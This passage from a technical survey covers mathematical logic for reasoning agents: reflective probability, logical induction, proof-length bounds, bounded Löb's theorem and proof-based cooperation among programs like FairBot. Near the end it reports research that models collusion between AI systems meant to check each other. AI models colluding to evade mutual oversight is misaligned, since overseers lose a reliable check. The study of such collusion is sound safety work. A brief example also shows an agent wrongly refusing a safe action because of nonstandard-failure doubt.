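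Campbell-Moore keeps the standard numbers by giving some sentences a range instead of an exact probability. Alice's belief about her promotion, for example, might have only the value "between 0 and 1". A suitable form of the Gaifman condition can then hold, but some ordinary laws of probability fail. When L is the liar sentence, "L or not L" does not get probability 1. Campbell-Moore's axioms are complete only with the ω-rule, which finite proofs cannot use.

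### Truth values between 0 and 1

We can also keep True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence and change the logic. Jan Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic allows any real number from 0 to 1 as a truth value. The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ, and φ → ψ has value 1 exactly when φ's value is no greater than ψ's, so the liar sentence gets 1/2. But Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved that adding such a truth predicate to arithmetic gives an ω-inconsistent theory.

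The logic has a "strong conjunction" that adds up shortfalls, where a sentence's shortfall is 1 minus its value. If two sentences each have a shortfall of 0.1, their strong conjunction has a shortfall of 0.2. Joining n copies of a sentence multiplies its shortfall by n, up to a maximum of 1. Let S be the sentence "for some n, the strong conjunction of n copies of S is not true", and let d be its shortfall. No real number can be the value of d. If d is 0, every such conjunction has value 1, so S has value 0 and d would have to be 1. If d is positive, the conjunction of enough copies has value 0, so S has value 1 and d would have to be 0.

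In *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, Bacon (2011) traces the problem to the rule that if φ implies that some x has a property, then for some particular x, φ implies that x has it. Bacon describes two fairly strong parts of Łukasiewicz logic that lack this rule, but leaves open whether either allows a truth predicate over the standard numbers.

*Infinitesimally False*, an essay that Abram Demski co-wrote, proposes to keep the logic and add infinitesimal truth values. "For some n" then covers the numbers up to a fixed nonstandard number N. If S has value 1 − d, that value must equal the largest of d, 2d, ..., Nd. So 1 − d = Nd, which gives d = 1/(N+1), and S is infinitesimally less than fully true. S is still almost fully true when joined to itself any standard number of times, but almost fully false when joined to itself N times.

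Demski and the co-author admit that truth may not really be inside the theory. If "for every n" stops at N, there may be no numbers beyond N, and the theory may not have a number for N itself. The proposal might then give only a hierarchy of theories, each able to describe truth for smaller ones, as in Tarski's solution. They offer no proof either way. In the comments, one of them also concedes that the logic cannot express a sentence such as "this sentence has truth value exactly 0", though sentences can come as close to it as we like.

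### Is an infinitesimal error harmless?

In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the draft's authors defended the inexactness by comparing it to programming, where programmers never rely on exact comparisons between rounded decimals. Errors smaller than any positive real number seem even less worrying than rounding errors.

Some truth theorists similarly accept theories that have no standard model. The logician Michael Sheard has argued that ω-inconsistency does not seriously impede their use, and Shunsuke Yatabe has defended them by pointing to their link with co-induction. Computer scientists use co-induction to define infinite objects, such as endless streams of data, without a base case. In *Truth without Standard Models*, Barrio and Da Re reply that we can use co-induction in computer science without accepting it in a theory of truth. They also object that in a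 truth theory with no standard model, the predicate "is a sentence" always applies to some things that are not sentences.

The damage can be limited, as the defenders say. Unlike PA + ¬Con(PA), the stronger system of Cieśliński and colleagues proves no false halting claims, since such claims belong to ordinary arithmetic. A reflective ℙ that gives T₀ probability 1 is also correct about every arithmetical sentence. This protection does not cover the agents at the button, because they consult ℙ, which no program can compute, so "someone presses" is not a sentence of arithmetic.

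If the agents discount the future, the infinitesimal errors don't keep the first agent from pressing the button. If each step of delay halves the value of a press, then pressing later is worth at most half as much in every model, standard or nonstandard, and a press at a nonstandard step is worth only an infinitesimal amount. Fallenstein suggested restricting reflective oracles to goals of this kind, where sufficiently late actions make little difference.

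Without discounting, a press at a nonstandard step counts as much as a press now. The agents can be right about their own probabilities to within any margin, and right that each particular agent waits, yet still be wrong to be 99% confident that someone presses. The error in a belief about infinitely many agents can be large even when the error in each belief about a single agent is arbitrarily small.

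Infinitesimals can also mislead an agent that faces a single choice. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* imagined an agent choosing between $5 and a gamble that pays $10 unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence is "the probability of this sentence is below 0.1", so its probability is 0.1 and the gamble is worth $9. Suppose the agent is sure it will take the $5. In the nonstandard models, its probability of gambling can be infinitesimal rather than 0. The probability of the sentence, given that the agent gambles, is then one infinitesimal divided by another, which can be any number from 0 to 1. If this conditional probability is above 0.5, the agent values the gamble at less than $5 and takes the $5, as it expected.

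## Agents that learn general statements from instances (2012 to 2016, and after)

An agent that cannot prove "the system never enters a forbidden state" can still check one cycle after another. Let P(n) mean that the system is not in a forbidden state at cycle n. If the agent verifies P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on without end, must its probability that P holds for every number converge to 1?

The laws of probability do not require this. If no finite number of instances proves the general statement, then by compactness all the instances together are consistent with "some n lacks P". In a model where all of these sentences hold, the exception is a nonstandard number, so it fits all the evidence and checking particular cases will never reach it.

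For example, suppose an agent starts with these probabilities:

- 40% that P holds of every number.
- 50% that P fails for some standard number. Half of this is for a first failure at 0, a quarter for a first failure at 1, and so on.
- 10% that P fails only for nonstandard numbers.

After k successful checks, the probability that P holds of every number is 0.4 / (0.5 + 1/2ᵏ⁺¹).

| Successful checks | P holds of every number | P holds of the next thousand |
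|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 77.6% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 99.9% |
| Limit | 80% | 100% |

Each check lowers the probability only of the standard exceptions. The agent becomes nearly certain that the statement holds in any fixed number of further cases, but its probability for a nonstandard exception rises from 10% towards 20%.

### Gaifman's condition

The Gaifman condition, which the reflective probabilities of the last section violate, rules out such priors. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed it in 1964. For general statements it requires that, for every formula φ,

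ℙ(∀x φ(x)) = lim ℙ(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ ... ∧ φ(n)) as n grows.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is the weight on nonstandard exceptions. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, developed the theory further for languages that contain arithmetic.

The general statement implies each of its instances, so its probability after n successful checks is its prior probability divided by the prior probability that all n instances hold. This ratio tends to 1 exactly when the general statement's prior probability is positive and Gaifman's condition holds for φ. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) uses ravens to show what happens when that prior is zero. If an agent treats the colour of each raven as an independent coin toss, then after any number of black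 ravens it still gives the next one a 50% chance of being black and remains certain that some raven is not black.

If a coherent ℙ gives PA's theorems probability 1 and satisfies the condition, it must give every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. PA settles simple sentences such as 2 + 2 = 4 by calculation, so ℙ gives those the correct probabilities. If ℙ gives every instance of a general statement the correct probability, the condition ensures that the general statement gets the correct probability too. Every arithmetical sentence is built up in this way, so the result holds for all of them. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines the set of arithmetical truths. But a program whose outputs converged to ℙ would yield such a formula, so no such program exists.

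### Priors that learn but cannot be computed

Hutter, Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther wanted a prior that could learn any general statement that might be true. They used models in which every false general statement has an exception with a name in the language. If the only names for numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the exception must be a standard number. They proved that a prior can learn every general statement that holds in some such model if and only if it satisfies Gaifman's condition and a second one, which they named after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. The second condition requires the prior to give positive probability to every sentence that holds in some such model.

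Such a prior can be built from a list χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, … of all the sentences that hold in at least one of these models. For each χᵢ, one of these models in which χᵢ holds is chosen and given the weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it holds. Each χᵢ therefore has a positive probability, and Gaifman's condition holds because no chosen model contains an unnamed exception.

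Suppose the language has an operator for "the one thing that lacks P". If P fails only at a nonstandard number, the operator provides a name for that number. Gaifman's condition then has to cover this name as well as 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out of their logic for this reason.

No program can carry out the construction, because no program can decide which sentences have a suitable model. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* describes an agent that would use the prior, but calls it "fictitious" and leaves open how to approximate it.

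In 2012, Abram Demski proposed a different prior, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes as coherent and computably approximable. The prior builds a random theory by drawing sentences one at a time and keeping those consistent with the ones already kept. If the theory starts from PA, it may draw ¬Con(PA) early on. That sentence is consistent with PA, so it stays, and the finished theory has only nonstandard models. This prior therefore violates Gaifman's condition.

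### The cost of believing every true "never"

An agent might not need Gaifman's condition in full. Safety claims are Π1, so it could be enough to come to believe every true Π1 sentence. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that a computable agent that does this will give some short, true Π2 sentences arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. Π2 sentences have the form of "every request is eventually answered". MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result.

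A self-referential sentence shows why. Let a program compute ℙₙ(φ), the agent's probability for φ on day n, and suppose that these values converge to a limit ℙ∞(φ). Suppose also that ℙ∞ gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1, and that the probabilities of two contradictory sentences never add up to more than 1. Let ψ be the Π2 sentence

"for every k and N, there is a day n after N on which ℙₙ(ψ) < 1/k".

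1. Every false Π2 sentence has limiting probability 0. If "for every n there is a suitable m" is false, some particular n has no suitable m. "This n has no suitable m" is a true Π1 sentence, so its limiting probability is 1. It contradicts the Π2 sentence, which must therefore have limiting probability 0.
2. Suppose ψ is false. Then for some k, the probability of ψ eventually stays at or above 1/k, so its limit is positive. This contradicts line 1.
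3. So ψ is true. Its probability falls below every 1/k again and again, and since it converges, its limit is 0.

The agent thus ends up assigning probability 0 to a true sentence. The sentence is contrived, and the proof does not show that the agent would disbelieve any liveness claim an engineer cares about.

If we require the limiting probabilities to be fully coherent, no such agent exists. Imagine a switch that turns on when the agent's probability for a sentence δ rises above 0.6, turns off when it falls below 0.4, and otherwise stays as it is. Since the probability converges, the switch eventually stops changing. Let δ be the sentence "from some day on, the switch stays off". If δ is true, then for some N, "the switch is off on every day after N" is a true Π1 sentence. Its limiting probability is 1, and it implies δ, so δ also has limiting probability 1. But then the switch ends up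 on, which contradicts δ. If δ is false, then for some N, "the switch is on on every day after N" is a true Π1 sentence. It implies ¬δ, so δ has limiting probability 0 and the switch ends up off, which contradicts ¬δ.

A designer therefore has to give up either a computable method, coherence in the limit, or certainty about every true "never".

### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives up the last of these. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If ℙₙ(φ) = 0.5, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents on day n. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems, for example, by day n, every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

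A trader is a program that places orders every day. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Its orders may depend on current and past prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot suddenly turn a purchase into a sale. This makes it possible to price even the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents".

Before anyone knows which sentences are true, a trader's shares have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day. Once the theorem appears, each purchase brings a sure profit of 50 cents.

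A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market for any theory whose axioms a program can list. Because orders are continuous, there are always prices at which a given trader has nothing to gain by trading. The program combines more and more traders into one, and each day it looks for prices at which this combined trader makes no trades. The method is far too slow for practical use.

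### Certain of every instance, unsure of the rule

The prices of a logical inductor converge. If the price of some sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. *Logical Induction* uses similar traders to show that the limiting prices are coherent and give every theorem of PA probability 1.

The market also learns individual instances before anyone proves them. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then ℙₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if their proofs are extremely long. For example, let φₙ be "PA has no proof of 0=1 with fewer than 10ⁿ characters". Each φₙ is provable by checking finitely many strings. For large n, the market gives φₙ a probability close to 1 by day n, long before such a check could finish.

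The limiting probability of Con(PA) itself, however, is below 1, because PA does not prove it and a logical inductor gives a limiting probability below 1 to every sentence that its theory does not prove. A trader with $1 could buy shares in ¬Con(PA), spending 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for at most $1. PA never refutes ¬Con(PA), so on every day some permitted labelling makes it true, and each share is worth $1 under that labelling. The trader would then exploit the market. Since a logical inductor cannot be exploited, the price of ¬Con(PA) must stay above some positive number.

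A trader who knows that PA is consistent cannot correct this price. Suppose Con(PA) settles at 90 cents and the trader buys a share every day. No theorem establishes that the shares are worth anything, so some labelling always values them at zero. The trader's possible loss therefore grows by about 90 cents a day. The trader also cannot restrict the bets to standard numbers, because no formula singles those numbers out.

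Every instance of Con(PA) thus has limiting probability 1, as does every finite conjunction of instances, but Con(PA) itself does not, which violates Gaifman's condition. *Logical Induction* also shows that if PA does not prove φ, the limiting probability of φ is at most 1 − C/2ˡ, where C is a fixed positive constant and l is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints φ. This bound is further below 1 for simpler statements.

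Conditioning on Con(PA) removes the doubt about it. The conditional prices form a logical inductor for PA + Con(PA), but the consistency of that theory is then in doubt. Conditioning on ¬Con(PA) works just as well formally and gives a logical inductor for PA + ¬Con(PA). Its prices converge to 1 on the statement that the search for a contradiction stops and, for each n, on the statement that it does not stop within n steps. No trader can exploit this error, because the definition of exploitation depends on consistency rather than truth.

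### Planning on "this never happens"

Suppose a machine never fails, but the agent's theory cannot prove this, and the agent's probability for "it never fails" settles at 0.9. Running the machine earns $5, and a failure at any time would cost $100. The expected value of running it is $5 − 0.1 × $100 = −$5, so the agent refuses to run it. More checking doesn't help, because the agent assigns the remaining 10% to failures at nonstandard times.

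The agent decides correctly if later failures matter less. If every step of delay halves the cost, a failure after the first ten steps costs at most $100/2¹⁰, or about 10 cents. If such a failure has probability 0.1, its expected cost is at most about one cent. Once the agent is nearly certain that the first ten steps are safe, it runs the machine. Counting only failures before a deadline has the same effect. The probability of "no failure in the first trillion steps" tends to 1, because simulating the machine for that many steps gives a proof in PA.

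The error makes the agent too cautious about harm and too optimistic about rewards. A ticket that pays $1 if the machine ever fails is worth 10 cents to the agent, which would buy one every day even though none will ever pay. The seller's income has no limit, but this does not count as exploitation, because on each day there is a permitted labelling under which the seller owes $1 on every ticket.

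In the limit, a logical inductor doesn't make the more dangerous error of believing that the machine never fails when it does. If the machine fails at some step, PA proves this, and the probability of "it never fails" goes to 0. But this may happen only after the failure, and until then the agent can be confident and wrong. An agent that cares about an unlimited future can't tell from a high probability for "never" or a long record of successful checks whether the remaining doubt concerns a real failure or a nonstandard one.

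### Later work

*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* argues that countable additivity is the right norm for agents with limited computing power, because on a large class of spaces no merely finitely additive probability measure is computable. Countable additivity does not exclude nonstandard exceptions. Once nonstandard models are allowed, every coherent assignment is countably additive, including the prior with 40%, 50% and 10%. Gaifman's condition is stronger because it also requires the nonstandard exceptions to have total weight 0.

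*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that the order in which an agent sees proofs can mislead it. The agent has coherent, computable probabilities and updates on each new theorem. Learning that φ implies ψ tends to lower the probability of φ and raise that of ψ. For example, someone may come to doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. A "troll" who chooses which true implications to prove can push the probability of a statement as low or as high as they like.

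*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that prevents this manipulation. The prior also builds a theory by drawing sentences at random. While a sentence is undecided, its probability is at least the chance of drawing it next, and at most 1 minus the chance of drawing its negation next. The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that are never decided. But the upper bound also applies to Con(PA), so checking instances can never raise its probability above a fixed value below 1.

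## What changes when proofs must be short (1986 to 2016, and after)

No real computer can search for proofs forever. This suggests an objection to much of the theory so far: if an agent gives up after a fixed time, it will never find a proof of nonstandard length, so such proofs cannot affect it.

The objection is correct for any single search. Let □ₖφ be the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". If k is a million, only finitely many strings are short enough, and a program can check them all. PA therefore proves or refutes □ₖφ, so the sentence has the same truth value in every model of PA. Even PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that PA has no contradiction of a million symbols or fewer.

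The difficulty returns when the limit on proof length varies. Let FairBot(k) be a FairBot that looks only for PA proofs of at most k symbols. For each k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, PA + ¬Con(PA) correctly proves that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot. But it also proves that there is some k for which FairBot(k) cooperates with DefectBot, because a large enough limit would let the program use the supposed contradiction in PA to prove that DefectBot cooperates. The theory is therefore ω-inconsistent about these programs, even though they all halt.

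A nonstandard model can also contain a contradiction close to numbers that look normal. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that if a and c are nonstandard numbers in a nonstandard model of PA, with c smaller than a, then some other model agrees with the first on all numbers up to a but contains a proof of 0=1 with a code below 2^(a^c). So knowing everything about the numbers up to a does not settle whether a contradiction lies between a and 2^(a^c).

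### The cost of checking oneself

Let Con(PA, n) be the sentence "no PA proof of 0=1 has n symbols or fewer". PA proves this for each n separately, but it cannot prove it for all n at once, because that would mean proving Con(PA). An agent whose proofs are limited to n symbols could therefore use PA to check its own reliability before each decision. Whether this is practical depends on how long the proof of Con(PA, n) has to be.

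Checking every string is infeasible, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) traces the search for a shorter proof to Harvey Friedman, who proved in 1979 that the length must be at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0. Friedman asked whether a polynomial length, meaning at most some fixed power of n, would be enough, and Pudlák showed in 1986 that it is.

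Pudlák's method uses truth definitions instead of examining the strings. The formulas in a proof of n symbols have connectives and quantifiers nested at most n deep. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n it can define truth for formulas up to that depth. It can then prove that the axioms up to that depth are true and that each rule preserves truth, so every line of a proof with at most n symbols is true. Since 0=1 is false, it is not one of those lines. Each depth needs its own truth definition, so these proofs do not combine into a single proof of Con(PA).

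Pudlák's handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* gives more precise bounds. For a large class of theories with finitely many axioms, a length proportional to n is enough. In a calculus that lets a proof introduce a name for something already shown to exist, the length must be at least about n/(log n)². The table compares the lengths of some related proofs.

| What is proved | Theory used | Length of the proof |
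|---|---|---|
| Con(PA, n) | PA | Polynomial in n, and at least n^ε |
| Con(PA, n) | PA + Con(PA) | About log n |
| "PA proves Con(PA, n)" | PA | About log n |
| Con(PA + Con(PA), n) | PA | Exponential by the known method |

In the second row, the proof consists only of writing down n and substituting it into the axiom Con(PA). The argument behind the third row is also short. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(PA, n). If PA is consistent, checking all strings up to length n proves Con(PA, n). So the agent can give a short proof that a proof of Con(PA, n) exists. But it cannot infer Con(PA, n) from □Con(PA, n), so it still has to write out the longer proof.

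A program can produce these longer proofs in polynomial time, according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020). A proof for one limit also covers all smaller limits, so an agent with a fixed limit needs only one proof. But n must be larger than the agent's ordinary proofs require, because Con(PA, n) rules out a proof of the false claim that a program stops within t steps only if n covers both that proof and a refutation that writes out the t steps.

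A proof of Con(PA, n) in PA also shouldn't reassure someone who doubts PA, since an inconsistent theory would prove the same sentence. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic called Ulphia, who finds the unlimited claim "PA is consistent" meaningless but accepts some simple reasoning principles. If those principles proved Con(PA, n) for an n near the limit of what anyone could write out, Ulphia would have good reason to stop looking for contradictions. However, Pudlák and others conjecture that in weaker systems the length of these proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. If so, any proof that Ulphia can read rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

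An agent that uses PA has a similar problem if it wants to approve a successor that uses PA + Con(PA). Pudlák conjectures that PA has no polynomial-length proofs for the last row of the table. Proving this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA does have polynomial-length proofs when the successor adds only "slow consistency", a weaker axiom which says that the nth part of PA is consistent if a certain very fast-growing function has a value at n.

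### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Two FairBots with unlimited searches cooperate because of Löb's theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that they also cooperate when their searches are limited, if the limit is large enough. It can seem instead that each would wait for the other until its search ran out. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

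Critch's theorem concerns a formula p(k) with one variable. In the case that FairBot needs, it states:

If PA proves, for all k, that □ₖp(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold K such that PA proves p(k) for all k > K.

The proof system must allow the number k to be written in about log k symbols, as in binary. Suppose that whenever φ has a proof of at most n symbols, PA can prove this fact within length e(n). Critch also requires e(C·log k) to become negligible compared with k as k grows, for every constant C. The general version allows other search limits f(k) in place of k, provided f meets the same condition.

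The argument follows Löb's. Choose two smaller limits that depend on k, a short one s and a medium one m. The short limit must grow faster than log k, m faster than e(s), and k faster than m. Gödel's method gives a formula L(k) for which PA proves L(k) ↔ (□ₛL(k) → p(k)). For all large enough k, PA then proves each of the following:

1. □ₛL(k) → □ₘ□ₛL(k), because e(s) is less than m.
2. □ₛL(k) → □ₖp(k). Joining the proofs of L(k) and □ₛL(k) gives a proof of p(k), with a length of s + m plus some multiple of log k. This is less than k.
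3. □ₛL(k) → p(k), by the assumption that □ₖp(k) → p(k).
4. L(k), because line 3 is what L(k) is equivalent to.
5. □ₛL(k), because L(k) has a short enough proof.
6. p(k), from lines 3 and 5.

Line 5 replaces the step "□L, because PA has just proved L" in Löb's proof. With a limit, PA's proof of L(k) must also fit within s symbols. It does, because lines 1 to 4 are one general argument, of fixed length, for all large k. Writing a particular k and substituting it adds about log k symbols.

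Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates. So PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, and by Critch's theorem the two copies cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

The theorem does not specify the size of the threshold. Critch expected e(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced this assumption with a computer-checked proof. Their bound on e(n), a polynomial of degree 16, still satisfies Critch's condition. But (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³², so a threshold calculated from this bound could be far too large for any real proof search. The true threshold may be much lower.

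Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. Levine writes that an explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Part of the task is to show that a specific proof system proves the comparisons between limits. Lines 1 and 2 use these comparisons as steps in PA, so PA has to prove them for all large k, which means they must also hold for nonstandard k.

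### Reasoning about an opponent's search

Critch also considers two different agents, A with limit m and B with limit n. The limit m can be too small for A even to state a claim about B, because the claim must include B's source code, which contains the number n. If n has 10,000 binary digits and A can search only proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, A cannot write down "B cooperates with me", let alone prove it.

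Critch therefore gives each agent an allowance G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its opponent's source code. A searches proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) symbols. If G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ) for some function f that grows more slowly than k but faster than e(C·log k) for every constant C, then any two such agents cooperate once m and n are large enough.

Suppose the opponent's source code has ℓ = 1,000 characters. If e(n) is proportional to n, we can choose f(k) = (log₂ k)², and the allowance must exceed 6ℓ², or six million symbols. If e(n) grows like n¹⁶, we can choose f(k) = (log₂ k)¹⁷, and the allowance must exceed 6ℓ¹⁷, or 6 × 10⁵¹ symbols.

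These agents reason about searches that succeed, but showing that a search fails can take a longer proof. Suppose B looks for a proof, within k symbols, of a sentence that PA easily refutes, and cooperates if it finds none. B does cooperate, but FairBot can prove this only by proving that B's search fails. If the search succeeded, there would be a proof of a contradiction in PA only slightly longer than k symbols, so FairBot can use a proof of Con(PA, n) for some n just above k.

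If such a proof takes k² symbols and B's limit is 100, FairBot needs a limit of 10,000. A third agent that has to prove that a search with FairBot's limit fails needs 100 million, and a fourth needs 10¹⁶. If the proof takes only 10 × k symbols, the four limits are 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Pudlák's bounds for PA allow either rate of growth.

A proof that a search fails cannot always fit within that search's own length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proved statement would be false, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails could be extended in a few steps to a proof that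 AntiBot defects, so it must be about k symbols long or longer.

This affects PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The second proof often has to show that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version that uses one theory and one length limit for both checks. Two copies of it cooperate if the proofs of failure fit within the limit and defect if they don't. It is unknown which happens, because that depends on whether Con(PA, n) has a proof of about n symbols. The original PrudentBot used PA + Con(PA) for the second check. In that theory, Con(PA, n) has a proof of only about log n symbols, so the original version should avoid this problem.

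### Payor's lemma

A later argument for cooperation uses less self-reference. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a 2023 post by Critch, is based on a lemma by James Payor:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof takes five steps:

1. x → (□x → x) is true by ordinary logic.
2. So □x → □(□x → x).
3. By the assumption, □x → x.
4. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x).
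5. By the assumption again, x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads x as "the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that it cooperates if one can prove that it will. If the members cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy, the lemma shows that they do cooperate.

The proof needs no specially constructed sentence like L, because the agents' rule supplies the self-reference. It also doesn't need □φ → □□φ, one of the three facts that Löb's proof uses. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic.

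This should also shorten the proofs the argument needs when proof length is limited. In Critch's theorem, the function e enters through □ₛL(k) → □ₘ□ₛL(k), a bounded form of the fact that Payor does not use. Suppose agents cooperate if they find a proof of □ⱼx → x within k symbols, where j is less than k by a suitable multiple of log k. Step 2 then needs only enough extra symbols to write k and join two proofs, so the sixteenth power disappears. Critch's post estimates that the new proofs are roughly three times as efficient as those that use Löb's theorem.

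With unlimited proof searches, the two rules lead to the same behaviour. By Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so, as *Is there only one FairBot?* points out, Payor's condition is FairBot's in another form. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) gives five closely related designs. Researchers hope that Payor's lemma will work for agents that assign probabilities, where Löb's theorem fails, but in May 2026 the reference page *Payor's Lemma* still presented this only as a possibility.

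### Computer-checked results and simulations

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) applies bounded Löb to FairBot's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD with a large enough proof-length limit nonetheless defect against each other. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

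The outcome between FairBot and CUPOD was an open question until Duclaux and colleagues settled it with a symmetry argument. In their proof system, swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD and CUPOD into FairBot. Their proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, and in either case the two programs take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. This holds for every limit on proof length, however small.

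Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a published claim about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against everyone once its proof-length limit is large enough, although the 2022 work held that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the implication, because the implication's first half would be false. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, which by bounded Löb implies that it does defect.

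They checked these results in the proof assistant Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. They proved what the programs would do rather than running the programs' proof searches, which are finite but impractically long. Levine suggests an experiment that runs real searches, with a weak proof system and two simple agents, to find the smallest limit at which the agents cooperate.

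Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation under the assumption that the uncertain proofs of failure do not fit within the limit, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption. Cooperation is the bad outcome here, because the researchers use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

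Programs can instead simulate their opponents, and they can avoid an endless loop if each sometimes acts without simulating. Levine reports that supporters consider this approach more robust than using Löb's theorem.

### What a limit removes and what it makes expensive

A limit on proof length ensures that a particular agent halts. Any consistent theory containing PA therefore proves which action the agent takes and cannot prove that it takes a different one, even if the theory has a false axiom.

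Limiting proof length does not remove self-fulfilling proofs, because these can be short, as in Eisenstat's version of the Troll Bridge problem. It also does not fix false claims about infinitely many agents, such as the theorem that one of the agents at the button would press it.

When proofs must be short, whether an agent can trust its successor depends on how long a proof the agent can produce. PA cannot prove □φ → φ unless it already proves φ, but it proves □ₖφ → φ for each particular k. Pudlák's truth definitions keep the length of this proof polynomial in k and the length of φ. An agent that uses PA can therefore approve a successor that uses PA with proofs of length at most k, if the agent can produce a proof that long.

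If the agent must show that everything the successor proves is true, it must prove Con(PA, k). In the calculus that allows names, that proof takes at least about k/(log k)² symbols. Ignoring constants, an agent with limit n can approve only successors with limits up to n(log n)², so for large n it cannot approve a successor with limit n².

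## Proving consistency one derivation at a time (2019 to 2026)

PA cannot prove the sentence Con(PA), and people usually conclude that PA cannot prove its own consistency. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued since 2019 that this does not follow. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2020), he accepts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem but denies that Con(PA) fairly expresses consistency when the question is what PA can prove.

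Every actual derivation has a standard number as its code, and Con(PA) fails only in models where a nonstandard element counts as a proof of 0=1. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency, and that PA fails to prove Con(PA) only because PA's language cannot distinguish standard proof codes from nonstandard ones.

In *Forward*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Artemov (2019) compares the usual view to a bad argument about real numbers. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no real solution. Someone might argue that a theory of the complex numbers cannot prove this, because x = i is a solution, but i is not a real number.

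Artemov uses the consistency schema instead of Con(PA). The schema is an infinite list of sentences that begins with "0 does not code a PA proof of 0=1" and "1 does not code a PA proof of 0=1". PA's induction principle is also an infinite list of sentences, and nobody demands that it be a single sentence.

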